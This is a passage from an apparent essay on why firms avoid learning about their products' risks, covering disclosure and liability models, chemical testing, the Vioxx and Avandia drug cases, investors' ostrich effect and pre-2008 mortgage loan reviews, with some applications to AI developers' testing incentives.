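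This chain breaks if some firms really don't know how harmful their product is. In the example in the table, 57% of the silent firms under voluntary disclosure have never tested, and 43% have tested and are hiding bad news. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they expect harm of about $5.71 from each. A firm that knows its product does $6 of harm benefits from being grouped with the untested firms. The honest but untested firm loses, because buyers treat it as worse than it probably is.

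A firm that has not tested its product would like to prove that it is not hiding a result, but Polinsky and Shavell assume that no auditor could certify this. They also assume that the government can at least sometimes discover whether a firm has a result. They concede that these assumptions are in tension, but argue that the government, unlike an auditor, can issue subpoenas and make people testify under oath. If the government could not discover hidden results either, firms could ignore a duty to disclose, and mandatory disclosure would work much like voluntary disclosure.

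Silence also protects a firm less when everyone knows that testing is cheap. Daughety and Reinganum, in *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, point out that if testing cost nothing, sceptical customers would push the firm to test and then publish the results. An AI developer that said nothing about a routine test that all its competitors run would therefore look more suspicious than one that said nothing about a difficult new experiment.

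### How liability changes the value of looking

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell assume that buyers are fully compensated, so buyers no longer care how harmful the product is, and news about the harm doesn't affect sales. The firm therefore gains nothing by hiding test results from them, and mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect. The firm still gains from testing because it now bears the cost of the harm, and knowing that cost helps it set a better price.

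Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. Firms in Polinsky and Shavell's model always take reasonable care, so they pay nothing and buyers bear the harm. Mandatory and voluntary disclosure therefore lead to different results again. But the model's firms choose their level of care before they learn h, so a test result cannot change how much care a firm owes.

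Two earlier papers, Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) and Kaplow and Shavell's *Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice* (1992), allow for this. Both conclude that strict liability gives firms the right incentive to seek information. Kaplow and Shavell find the incentive too strong under negligence, while Shavell finds that it depends on how courts define negligence.

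An invented example shows how much the definition matters. An accident with a firm's product is equally likely to cause harm of 40 or 120, and the firm can find out which for free. It can spend 4, 9, 16 or 36 on care, which reduces the chance of an accident to 45%, 35%, 25% or 5%. The expected cost to society, which is the spending on care plus the expected harm, is lowest if the firm spends 4 when it knows the harm is low, 36 when it knows the harm is high, and 16 when it doesn't know. Finding out lowers that cost from 36 to an average of 32.

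| Rule | Firm's expected cost if it doesn't look | Firm's expected cost if it looks | Value of looking to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 36 | 32 | 4 |
| Negligence, with care judged by the true danger | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Negligence, with care judged by what the firm knew | 16 | 20 | −4 |
| Negligence, with failure to look counted as negligent | 36 | 20 | 16 |

Under strict liability, the firm gains as much from the test as society does. If courts instead judge its care by the true danger, it gains 10, because knowing the danger lets it spend just enough on care to escape liability. It would then pay up to 10 for a test worth only 4 to society, which is the excess that Kaplow and Shavell describe.

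The third rule makes ignorance profitable. A firm that hasn't looked owes care of 16 and pays nothing for any harm once it has taken that care. A firm that looks owes either 4 or 36, an average of 20. It therefore loses an average of 4 by looking, even though the information is free and society would gain 4. This happens when the care a firm owes rises faster than the danger.

Shavell calls the fourth rule "complete" negligence. It removes the reward for ignorance by making the uninformed firm pay for all the harm. A court can move toward this rule by asking what a firm should have known. Poggi and Strulovici's *Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (2020) gives the example of a California court that in 2019 required the paint maker Sherwin-Williams to pay hundreds of millions of dollars to deal with old lead paint. In their summary, the court argued that the paint makers knew or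 should have known the dangers long before the United States banned the paint in 1978.

### How insurance can make knowledge costly

The right incentive under strict liability can disappear if the firm buys insurance. In *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) note that liability insurance is widespread and often shields people from the costs of their actions. They cite research that found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside company directors had to pay out of their own pockets.

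In the invented example, an uninformed firm under strict liability could spend 16 on care and buy full insurance for 20, for a certain total of 36. If the firm finds out how dangerous its product is, the insurer will set the price according to what it found. Care and insurance will then cost either 22 or 42, with equal chances. The average is only 32, but a cautious firm may prefer to pay 36 for certain. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call the risk of turning out to be in the expensive group "classification risk". A firm that already knows its product is dangerous can still insure against an accident, but it is too late to insure against being in that group.

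This makes ignorance attractive only if the firm dislikes risk enough, and a large company with many shareholders should dislike it less than a doctor in private practice would. The insurer must also be able to tell who has investigated their own risk. In earlier work, Bajtelsmit and Thistle found that investigating is worthwhile if the insurer can't tell.

A better policy can remove the problem. The insurer could charge every informed firm 28 and give a rebate of 32 to those that discover a serious danger and spend 36 on care. A firm with a dangerous product would pay 28 + 36 − 32 = 32, and one with a mild product would pay 28 + 4 = 32, so a firm that looked would save 4 whatever it found.

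### What if customers or tests are less reliable?

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, buyers grow suspicious when a firm is silent, but real buyers may not. Daughety and Reinganum find that even a small fraction of customers who assume that products are safe will weaken a firm's incentive to disclose, while unduly pessimistic customers strengthen it. In the extreme case where all 1,000 customers in the earlier table assumed the lower harm of $4 until told otherwise, a silent firm would earn $1,000, the same as it could earn with good news, so the test would be worth nothing to it.

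Even rational customers may not care whether an AI model is dangerous. In Polinsky and Shavell's economic model, the product hurts the people who buy it. But if a criminal uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital may never have been the developer's customer. Buyers who are in no danger themselves have little reason to pay more for an AI model whose tests found no dangerous capabilities, except perhaps to protect their reputations.

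Daughety and Reinganum add that if safer products cost more to make, a high price can itself be a sign of safety, so a firm's silence hides less from customers. They also point out that victims rarely recover everything they lose, because they pay their own legal costs and may struggle to prove what caused the harm. Customers therefore still care about safety under strict liability, and disclosure rules probably still matter there.

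The assumption about tests is even more doubtful for AI. Polinsky and Shavell's firm learns h exactly and can prove it, for instance by having a reputable outside body confirm the result. But *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the science of testing frontier models' abilities and tendencies as "nascent". It is also harder to prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability than that it has one, because a low score may only reflect weak elicitation. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of priorities for AI reliability and security research, suggests that developers may underinvest in detecting hidden harmful abilities, partly because they can have an incentive to understate what a model can do.

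This gives a developer a reason to choose a weak test. Suppose that a second test also costs 2 but catches only half of dangerous models, and that the developer must act on whatever it finds. The developer then has only a 10% chance of paying for safeguards and a 90% chance of a clean result. If it pays for none of the harm, it expects to earn 94 + 0.9b with the weak test and 90 + 0.8b with the good one. As long as customers can't tell the two tests apart, the weak one is always more profitable.

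Liability, unlike the premium, never makes the weak test the developer's best choice in this example. If there is no premium and the developer pays a share s of the harm, the weak test leaves it with 94 − 30s. That is better than not testing only if s is above 20%, and the good test, which still brings 90, is then better than either. This is because a developer that tests to avoid paying for harm wants to find the danger, rather than to get a certificate that reassures customers.

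### News that reaches competitors

Polinsky and Shavell also assume that every firm has a separate product, so one firm's result reveals nothing about another's. That assumption doesn't hold for medical devices. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration ended a reporting exemption for some devices and released 6 million previously withheld reports of adverse events. Kao and Cunningham (2026), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, found that innovation in the affected markets fell 17%, mainly because firms reacted to the news about their competitors' products.

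In AI, bad news about one model might instead encourage competitors. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has proof of a dangerous ability and must decide whether to warn the public. A warning helps defenders, for example by prompting them to patch software. But dangerous abilities tend to appear in more advanced models, so a rival may also take the warning as a sign that the laboratory is ahead, and speed up its own research. Laboratories with a valuable lead stay silent more often because they have the most to lose from this. In one of Ding's numerical examples, 18% of the advanced laboratories that find a danger publish a warning, compared with 28% of the others.

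Ding's laboratory already has its evidence, so staying silent means concealing it. But if the law required the laboratory to publish, it could avoid the competitive loss only by not finding the danger. That loss would add to the cost of a bad result, as the safeguards do in the first example.

### When the harm is more than the firm can pay

Strict liability gives the right incentive only if the firm can pay for the harm it does. In the first example, a developer legally responsible for the full 300 will still skip the test if it can pay no more than 50, because its share of the harm is then at most 1/6.

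The gap is much wider for rare disasters. Suppose the chance of danger is 0.2% instead of 20%, and the harm is 30,000 instead of 300. The expected harm is still 60, and society still loses 60 on average if the developer doesn't test. But the developer now tests only if it could pay at least 1,040, more than ten times what the model is worth to it.

In Poggi and Strulovici's model, a firm gathers evidence gradually and decides when to stop and launch. The regulator can penalise the firm only if damage occurs, and only up to a limit that is lower than the damage. If there is no penalty, the firm launches at once without gathering evidence. If the regulator always imposes the maximum penalty, the firm may gather evidence, but it launches on weaker evidence of safety than it should. This holds whenever the ratio of the damage to the product's benefit to society is higher than the ratio of the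 maximum penalty to the firm's profit.

They also find that firms with more reason to suspect their product gather more evidence before launching it. A firm that was sure its product was safe would have no use for a test, but as its doubts grow, the risk of a penalty makes the test result more valuable. The same is true in the first example when the developer tests because of liability. If the chance of danger rises from 20% to 50%, the share of harm that makes testing worthwhile falls slightly, from 16.7% to 14.7%.

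By contrast, a developer that pays for no harm and tests only to earn a premium becomes less likely to test as it grows more suspicious that its product is dangerous. If it must act on bad news, the same rise in the chance of danger increases the premium it needs from 12.5 to 44, because a clean result becomes less likely and expensive safeguards become more likely.

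## What happened when drug and chemical makers could choose whether to test?

Comparing drugs and industrial chemicals in the United States gives a rough idea of what firms do when they must look for harm and when they need not. Since 1938 drug makers have had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug is safe before selling it. Since 1962 they have also had to show that it works and wait for the agency's approval. Most industrial chemicals faced no such rule. A company could sell a new solvent without testing it, and the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 changed this only a little.

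In 1984 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, used a sample of 675 substances to estimate how much was known about the toxicity of each group of substances. The figures below come from Wagner's *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), a law review article that draws on the study.

| Category | Number of substances | No toxicity information | Enough for a complete health assessment |
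|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and their inactive ingredients | 1,815 | 25% | 18% |
| Pesticides and their inactive ingredients | 3,350 | 38% | 10% |
| Food additives | 8,627 | 46% | 5% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 3,410 | 56% | 2% |
| Other chemicals, 1 million pounds a year or more | 12,860 | 78% | 0% |
| Other chemicals, under 1 million pounds a year | 13,911 | 76% | 0% |
| Other chemicals, production unknown | 21,752 | 82% | 0% |

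The law explains only part of the difference. People swallow drugs on purpose, so a drug company would probably test more than a solvent maker under any rules. The other chemicals provide better evidence. Firms did not test the big sellers more, even though a toxicity test costs about the same whether a firm sells a little of a chemical or a lot. The Academies also found no relation between how much a chemical was tested and how worrying it looked.

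### Why a chemical maker could be safer not knowing

Wagner blames the courts in part. Someone who sues a manufacturer over a cancer must produce research showing that the product can cause it. The cancer may appear decades after the exposure and have several possible causes. Science can't resolve some of the doubts about the cause, since nobody can ethically feed people a suspected poison to see whether they react as mice do. Wagner calls other doubts "preventable" because standard laboratory tests would resolve them. The courts put the burden of both kinds on the victim. Victims can rarely pay for the tests and the government runs few, so if the manufacturer doesn't test, usually nobody does, and the victim has no case.

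She calls this "immunity for ignorance" and pairs it with a "penalty for knowledge", because a firm that tests its product may produce the evidence that its victims need. Some courts excuse a firm whose research was as thorough as the science of the day allowed, but the victim can often sue elsewhere. If the research falls slightly short of that standard, the firm loses the excuse and the victim can still use the bad results.

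An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a chemical has been on sale for years and there is a 20% chance that it has already done harm valued at 300. If nobody has tested it, victims can prove the cause in 5% of cases, so the maker expects to pay 3. If the maker's own test would raise that share to 90%, the maker expects to pay 54 if it tests. Even a free test would therefore add 51 to the expected claims for past harm, and it might save the maker less than that by preventing future harm.

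Shavell concludes that strict liability gives firms the right incentive to seek information. Wagner points out that this argument assumes victims can get their evidence from someone other than the firm. That assumption is a serious problem because, even under strict liability, victims must prove that the firm's product hurt them.

Wagner's own data fit her argument but don't prove it. For each of 43 chemicals, she typically found ten to a thousand times as many patents mentioning it as studies of its toxicity. The number of long-term animal studies had almost no correlation with the number of patents (0.09). Researchers at universities and research institutes, rather than at manufacturers, wrote 95% of the studies in humans. But she had picked the 43 from a list of chemicals that regulators knew little about, so she was bound to find few studies. Patent mentions are also a poor measure of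 what a firm spends, and manufacturers may have paid for some of the university research.

Manufacturers can fail to test for other reasons too. A full cancer study cost $2 million to $4 million in the 1990s, and if it cleared a chemical, every competitor selling the same chemical would benefit without paying. Wagner also cites a study of nine companies in which so many departments shared the design work that managers could wrongly assume somebody else had checked for hazards. The failure to test would then be due to inattention, like the dictator's failure to click the button. Wagner concedes that manufacturers might test in secret but doubts that many do, because courts have punished firms heavily when such research came to light.

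### A duty to report without a duty to test

The 1976 law made companies tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about evidence of serious risk, but it did not generally make them look for any. Economic models of disclosure predict that such rules discourage testing. The EPA could order tests, but it first had to show that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that many people were exposed to it. In 2005 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the law generally left the EPA with the cost and burden of obtaining data. According to Wagner, the EPA had received complete test data for only six chemicals by 1989, and only about 17% of companies' notices about new chemicals contained any information on long-term effects.

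In 1998, an EPA report still found no toxicity information for 43% of chemicals made in large volumes and a full set of basic data for only 7%, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, a research group that favours stronger regulation. The agency then asked manufacturers to supply the missing data voluntarily. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, judged that this produced public data on more chemicals, and faster, than any earlier effort, although the EPA could do little about companies that stayed out or sent poor data late. Many firms evidently didn't mind providing basic information once asked, so cost and habit may explain their earlier silence better than fear of what the data would show.

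Congress rewrote the law in 2016. The EPA can now order tests without first showing that a chemical may be dangerous, and a company can't sell a new chemical until the agency has ruled on its risks. The agency must also review the chemicals already on the market. But the law still doesn't require a standard set of tests for new chemicals, so a company can apply with very little data and wait to see what else the agency asks for. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2022) argues that liability rules should also push companies to investigate what they have deliberately left unknown.

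### Vioxx

Some drug harms appear only after long use by many people, so the approval process can miss them. Once a drug is approved, the company has much more choice about what to learn. Merck's painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) went on sale in May 1999 and reached peak sales of $2.5 billion a year. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* reports that more than 80 million people took it. Merck withdrew it in September 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

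Merck's staff worried about heart problems before Vioxx went on sale. *Recall Timeline*, a chronology by the law firm Saunders Lawyers, quotes a 1996 memo about a possible trial in which patients on Vioxx could not take aspirin. The writer saw a "substantial chance" that the Vioxx group would have significantly more cardiovascular problems. Later an outside scientist, Garret FitzGerald, suggested that Merck and a competitor examine the risk. Both turned him down, according to Prospect's *How Merck made a killing*, but Merck followed up his findings itself, so its refusal to work with him does not show that it was avoiding the information.

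Merck then ran VIGOR, the trial that exposed the problem. It began in January 1999 and gave 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis either Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck hoped to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach, and patients on Vioxx did have about half as many serious stomach and gut problems. But *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* gives heart attack rates of 0.5% for Vioxx and 0.1% for naproxen. Because nobody in the trial took a placebo, it could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them, and Merck preferred the second explanation.

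Merck sent this result to the FDA in June 2000, after the trial ended in March, according to the Senate Finance Committee. It was less open about the details. NPR's *Timeline* (2007) records that Merck had wanted to delay the analysis of the heart data, and that the paper sent to the *New England Journal of Medicine* included only 17 of the 20 heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx. The journal's editors later objected that the cut-off date for counting heart problems was a month earlier than the one for stomach problems. Leaving out three known heart attacks would be concealment rather than delay, though Merck's side defended the cut-off.

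In April 2000 Edward Scolnick, the head of Merck's research laboratories, wrote to a colleague that he was in "minor agony" about Vioxx's heart risk. He proposed a trial with 10,000 patients on Vioxx and 10,000 on Tylenol, and warned that without it they would not know for sure what was going on. Insurance Journal's *Merck Scientist Testifies on Concerns About Vioxx Safety, Pressure from FDA* (2005) reports his later testimony that the Vioxx team had called the trial impossible because taking Tylenol for so long would be unsafe. That is a reasonable objection to this trial, and we can infer little about motive from it.

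The most direct evidence of avoidance dates from the following month. According to the law firm's chronology, Merck rejected a study of the heart risk because "the implied message is not favorable". The stated concern was what people would conclude, rather than the price or the danger to patients. The "message" may even have been the one Merck would send by starting such a study, whatever the study found. But a law firm's chronology is a weak source, and we can't tell from one phrase who made the decision or what else they considered.

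Merck could also have tested its explanation by comparing naproxen with a placebo. The ethicist Ronald Green, in *Direct-to-Consumer Advertising and Pharmaceutical Ethics*, argues that nobody could have objected to such a trial on ethical grounds. If the trial had shown that naproxen protected the heart, it would have cleared Vioxx but also proved a benefit of a competing drug. Green suspects that managers were looking for ways to ignore the VIGOR finding. He goes too far in writing that Merck never tried to test its theory, since the Pink Sheet, a trade publication, quotes the company's account of a laboratory study in which naproxen behaved like aspirin. A lawyer whom Merck hired to investigate concluded that its scientists sincerely believed the theory. That may well be true, but Bénabou's work on groups suggests that people can sincerely hold a belief while avoiding information that might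 contradict it.

### The trial that Merck cancelled

By early 2002 Merck was close to starting a trial of Vioxx in 20,000 people with acute coronary syndrome, a condition in which heart disease causes chest pain. It had written a 70-page plan and approached outside researchers. Executives stopped the project in mid-March, days before the researchers meant to send the plan to the FDA. California Healthline's *New Documents Raise Questions About Merck’s Knowledge of Vioxx Risk*, which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, says the trial should have produced data by March 2004.

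Merck explained its decision in *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005), which it prepared after withdrawing the drug. The patients would have been medically unstable, and Vioxx carried some risk of bleeding and fluid retention. It was also unclear whether the results would apply to ordinary arthritis patients. Everyone in the trial would also have needed aspirin, which might have hidden any tendency of Vioxx to cause clots. The aspirin problem is a good reason, because a trial that hid the danger would have been worse than no trial. The timing still looks awkward, because Merck was just finishing a long argument with the FDA about heart warnings on the label, although it said this had no bearing on the decision.

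Merck chose instead to combine the heart data from three trials that compared Vioxx with a placebo in people with colon polyps, colon cancer or a raised risk of prostate cancer. The trials would include more than 25,000 patients in total. The polyp trial, APPROVe, began enrolling patients in February 2000, but the prostate trial, by far the largest, did not start until 2003 and was due to last six years. Merck was therefore studying the drug's heart risks, but it had accepted a long wait for the full answer while it kept selling the drug.

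Merck also had data from two trials in 2,143 people with early Alzheimer's disease or mild memory problems. In the first 18 months, 16 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 32 on placebo. After 18 months the pattern reversed, with 26 on Vioxx and 16 on placebo. The change over time was statistically significant, but Merck attributed it to chance because its pooled data from all trials, covering more than 32,000 patients, showed no such pattern. In the pooled data, the risk on Vioxx was 1.14 times the risk on placebo, with a confidence interval of 0.77 to 1.68, so an increase of two-thirds was still possible. Merck had the information but interpreted it in its own favor, for reasons that were defensible but not strong.

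Merck's reporting of deaths in the Alzheimer's trials is a clearer case of concealment. In July 2001 the company reported 29 deaths among 1,067 patients on Vioxx and 17 among 1,075 on placebo. It had apparently left out patients who died more than 14 days after they stopped taking the drug. Researchers quoted by Medical Xpress (2008) said this method "minimized the appearance of any mortality risk". They also noted that one of the trials had no independent board to monitor safety. California Healthline's *Merck Officials Reportedly Ignored Conclusion About Death in Vioxx Trial* reports that a senior scientist thought Vioxx had probably killed a 73-year-old woman in another trial. A vice president asked the scientist to change that view "so that we don't raise concerns", and Merck gave the cause of death as "unknown".

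APPROVe did have an independent board, and in September 2004 it told Merck that the drug appeared to be causing harm. By then, 45 of 1,287 patients on Vioxx (3.5%) had suffered heart trouble, compared with 25 of 1,299 on placebo (1.9%), according to KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*. Merck withdrew the drug a week later. Outside researchers who pooled the trials in 2009 concluded that anyone with all the data could have seen the danger in 2000, but outsiders didn't have all the data. Merck rejected their analysis, according to ABC News' *Vioxx Problems Known Years Before Recall*.

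Much of this record comes from lawsuits, in which the plaintiffs' lawyers chose the most damaging e-mails. Merck's lawyer Ted Mayer complained in *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* that the company's academic critics had left out the facts in its favour. He noted that Merck had won more than two-thirds of the cases juries had decided by then.

### Avandia

GlaxoSmithKline's handling of its diabetes drug Avandia (rosiglitazone) involved more concealment and less avoidance. The *New York Times* reported in 2010 that the company had begun a trial comparing Avandia with a competing drug, Actos, in 1999, the year Avandia went on sale. The trial found signs that Avandia posed a greater risk to the heart, and the company did not publish it. GlaxoSmithKline said the trial had added no significant new information.

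In 2006 the company gave the FDA an analysis of 42 of its trials, which suggested that Avandia raised the risk of certain heart problems by 31%. The public learned of this possible risk a year later, when the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski published their own analysis of 42 trials with about 28,000 patients. They counted 86 heart attacks on Avandia and 72 in the comparison groups, and estimated that the drug raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%. They could do this largely because GlaxoSmithKline had put its trial results online under a legal settlement over a different drug.

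GlaxoSmithKline had also been running RECORD, a heart-safety trial of 4,447 patients that European regulators had asked for. The results were published in 2009. In the trial, 321 patients on Avandia and 323 on other treatments went to hospital or died because of heart and circulatory disease, but heart failure was about twice as common on Avandia. The FDA restricted the drug in 2010 and lifted most of the restrictions in 2013. In 2012, GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty to failing to report some safety data on Avandia to the FDA. A company can therefore conceal data about a danger that later turns out to be smaller than people feared.

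### Companies that found their own bad news

Defenders of the industry can fairly reply that its own trials produced most of the bad news. Merck paid for both VIGOR and APPROVe. Nissen (2006) recalls in *ADAPT* that Pfizer announced in December 2004 that it was ending a polyp trial of Celebrex, Vioxx's main competitor, because that trial had also found more heart problems. A company determined to stay ignorant would hardly have paid for years of placebo-controlled research.

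But these trials could also have benefited the companies. VIGOR might have freed Vioxx from the usual stomach warning, and the polyp trials might have opened up a new use for each drug. In Merck's favour, its chief executive told PBS that the company's later cancer trials were designed from the outset to look for heart problems as well. Scolnick's comparison with Tylenol would have answered little besides the safety question, and Merck never ran it. Companies seem more willing to risk bad news from a trial that could also benefit them than from one that can only answer a safety question.

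### What the remedies could and could not do

The scandals of the 2000s led to new rules that make concealment harder. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish trials that had not been publicly registered from the start, and a 2007 US law made registration compulsory for most drug trials and required companies to post many of the results. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes the kind of concealment a register can expose. A paper claimed that Celebrex caused fewer ulcers than other painkillers after six months, although the researchers already had 12-month results that showed no advantage. A register lets readers check how long a trial was meant to last and ask for any missing results.

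A register does much less to prevent companies from avoiding tests, because it lists only trials that someone has decided to run. Merck stopped its 2002 heart trial before enrolling any patients, and a company could do the same today without leaving a public record. Like other duties to disclose, registration may discourage trials that could produce unwelcome results. Drug makers keep testing largely because they can't sell a new drug otherwise.

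The same 2007 law gave the FDA power to order a safety study after approval when it has reason to suspect a serious risk. Before that, it mostly had to rely on companies' promises. Such an order would have suited the situation after VIGOR, when there was a clear warning but no agreed way to follow it up. Many of these studies have started or finished late, and waiting can make a study impossible. The FDA ordered a large trial of Avandia against Actos but halted it in 2010, when many doctors thought it wrong to give patients a drug they suspected of causing heart attacks.

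Drug companies used to neglect testing drugs in children because children are a small market. Since 1997 the FDA has been able to reward a company for doing these tests with six extra months of protection from generic competition. For a drug that sells $2.5 billion a year, as Vioxx did at its peak, that protects about $1.25 billion in sales. The FDA sets out in writing which studies it wants, so the company can't substitute easier ones, and the company earns the reward even if the studies show that the drug is useless or harmful in children. But the reward depends on the drug's sales rather than on what children need, so companies have little reason to study a drug that few adults buy.

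## What did investors and banks do with bad news about their own assets?

Many private investors look at their savings a little less when the news is likely to be bad, and before the financial crisis of 2008 several large banks examined only a small part of what they were buying. They did this even though investors bear the loss themselves when they ignore bad news, as do a bank's owners, at least until a government rescues the bank. A chemical maker that doesn't test its product, by contrast, leaves most of the harm to other people.

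### Checking a retirement account

An investor who hears that the stock market has fallen can guess that their own savings have fallen too, but has to log in to their account to see by how much. Logging in is free and takes a minute. Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (*The ostrich effect*, 2009) predicted that people would log in less often after the market fell, because seeing a loss hurts more than suspecting one.

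Sweden's state pension system recorded about 10,900 logins a day between 2002 and 2004. Excluding logins in which people moved money, an extra 1% on the recent market return went with roughly 1% more account checks. At Vanguard, an American investment company with about 417,000 logins a day, the same rise went with 18,000 to 23,000 more logins a day, or around 5%.

In *Financial Attention*, Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) tracked individual investors rather than daily totals through 2007 and 2008. They randomly selected 100,000 accounts from a pool of 1.17 million Vanguard retirement accounts, choosing only among owners who received no paper statements so that logins would capture most of the times they checked their accounts. Logins fell by 9.5% the day after the Dow Jones index fell.

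Investors seem to have had at least as much reason to check their accounts in a falling market, since those who logged in after a fall were more likely to trade. Yet fewer logged in after falls, even when Sicherman and colleagues accounted for the number of front-page stories about the market. Newspapers might write more about rising markets and so remind people to look. The study also found that more people logged in on both Saturday and Sunday after a good week, although prices don't move at weekends and they could learn nothing new from the second login.

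The best check comes from 66,468 accounts that held no stocks. Most of their owners showed no clear pattern in when they logged in, but among the 1,707 who did, 67% logged in more after the market fell. A fall did not lose them money, and may even have been pleasant news if they compared themselves with stockholders.

Of the 100,000 investors, 10,962 logged in significantly less after market falls and 2,900 significantly more. If nobody responded to the market, the test would still put about 2,500 people in each group by chance. The first group is much larger than that, but the second is only slightly larger, so very few investors may really log in more after falls. For most investors, the records are too sparse to tell how they respond.

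Investors' avoidance of bad news had limits, as logins went up again after the rare days when the market fell by more than about 3%. *The Meerkat Effect* (Gherzi, Egan and colleagues, 2014) found that 617 British investors checked their accounts more both after the market rose and after ordinary falls. These investors had all traded more than once a year and had volunteered for a survey. They logged in on 37% of trading days, whereas the median investor in the Vanguard sample logged in on 36 days in two years. People who actively manage their investments may be less inclined to avoid bad news, which is mildly reassuring about professionals.

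*Attention Utility* (Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues, 2025) complicates the idea that investors who don't look at their losses are avoiding information. It used daily data on the shares held in about 97,000 British accounts. In the days after buying a share, investors were 3.7 percentage points more likely to log in if it had risen since the day before, so they must already have known how it was doing. The researchers then told investors how their biggest holding had performed and offered to pay them to answer questions about it. People whose share had gained were 20.8% more likely to accept. In a second experiment, doubling the payment had less effect than whether the share was up or down. Promising new information about the share made little difference.

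So part of the ostrich effect is not wanting to dwell on a known loss. Golman and colleagues' definition of avoidance covers this kind of inattention, but someone who already has the result needs a reason to act on it, rather than the test that would help someone who avoids finding out.

Avoiding bad financial news can be expensive. In *The Ostrich in Us*, Olafsson and Pagel found that bank customers checked their accounts less once the balance turned negative, and less still as the overdraft grew, which is when checking could save them the most in charges. Avoidance may help long-term savers, though. Sicherman and colleagues found that investors who checked their accounts less when markets fell also traded less at those times, so they had fewer chances to sell in a panic.

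### The loans nobody opened

Before 2008, Wall Street banks bought mortgages in bulk from the lenders that had made them, bundled them into securities and sold these to investors, a process called securitisation. The banks could inspect each pool of loans before buying it, and many hired Clayton Holdings, the largest American loan-review company, to do so. *All In*, a chapter of the final report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up in 2009, describes what Clayton found.

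Clayton's reviewers compared loan files with the lender's own rules and with any extra conditions the bank had set. A loan could pass, pass because a strength made up for a weakness, or fail. Between January 2006 and June 2007, 255,802 of 911,000 loans (28%) failed, according to Credit Slips' *They Really Did Know the Loans Were Bad…* (2010). The banks accepted 39% of the failed loans anyway, ranging from 29% at Goldman Sachs and Washington Mutual to 51% at JP Morgan.

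The banks also decided how many loans Clayton would review. Vicki Beal, a senior vice president of Clayton, told the Commission that the usual sample was 10% to 20% of a pool (*Testimony of Vicki Beal*, 2010). Samples fell as low as 5% at the height of the boom, according to HuffPost. Keith Johnson, Clayton's former president, recalled samples of 50% to 100% in the 1980s.

A hypothetical pool of 10,000 loans, with Clayton's average rates and a random sample of 10%, shows how little such a review could do.

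| | Loans | Of which would fail a review |
|---|---|---|
| Pool offered to the bank | 10,000 | 2,800 |
| Sampled | 1,000 | 280 |
| Failed but accepted anyway | 110 | 110 |
| Failed and sent back | 170 | 170 |
| Pool the bank buys | 9,830 | 2,630 |

The review lowers the share of failing loans from 28% to just under 27%. If the bank had sent back every reviewed loan that failed, the share would still be 26%. If it had reviewed all 10,000 loans but still waived 39% of the failures, the share would be 13%. The small samples let through far more bad loans than the waivers did, although the waivers attracted the most outrage afterwards.

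The Commission thought it reasonable to expect the unsampled loans to fail at the same rate. That rate may be too high, because some banks asked Clayton to look at the loans most likely to have problems, which would make the sample worse than the rest of the pool. Clayton was generally not told which kind of sample it had. But the banks knew how they had chosen it and could draw a larger one when the results were bad, which Beal said they did "on occasion".

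Lenders could also offer rejected loans again. The lender Fremont Investment & Loan put a rejected loan into new pools until buyers had rejected it three times. If reviewers randomly sample 10% of each pool, the chance that they even see the same loan in three consecutive pools is one in a thousand.

### Were the banks avoiding the answer?

There are innocent explanations for much of this. Clayton charged per loan, so a larger sample cost more. Beal cautioned that a failing grade did not mean a loan was bad, since a loan could fail because the borrower's credit score was 640 and the rules required 650. Some banks also added stricter conditions as lenders loosened their own rules, which would produce more failures and, after a second look, more waivers.

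Johnson blamed lenders' bargaining power. Lenders could sell to whichever bank made the least trouble, and he believed that banks waived loans through to keep their business. The law professor Kurt Eggert described the same pressure on sample sizes in a hearing transcript reproduced in Mehta's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (2010). He said lenders told Wall Street that anyone who wanted their loans would have to examine fewer of them. A bank in that position may have wanted to look harder but been unable to do so without losing business. That is a different problem from fearing what it would find, though the outcome for investors was the same.

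The banks used a high failure rate in the sample to negotiate a lower price for the whole pool, which suggests that they understood what it implied about the loans outside the sample. They then went beyond avoiding information and concealed it from investors. The documents they gave investors admitted that "a substantial number" of loans might be exceptions to the rules, but did not say how many loans anyone had checked or how many had failed.

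Rating agencies come closer to plain avoidance. Investors relied on their ratings, yet the agencies did not review individual mortgages. Johnson told the Commission that he had shown them some of Clayton's results and asked whether such data would help. He said they called the data "great" but didn't want it, and he guessed that this was because lower ratings would have lost them customers. Johnson was trying to interest them in a new Clayton product, so price may also have played a part.

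Another story from the hearings is weaker evidence than it sounds. A senior manager at Deutsche Bank disliked Clayton's new summary reports because they could be "misunderstood". Mehta presented the exchange as an example of a bank fearing liability, but Beal didn't mention liability in her testimony. She agreed with the manager that the reports could be misunderstood, because they were an early version and Deutsche Bank's way of grading made its loans look worse than other banks' loans.

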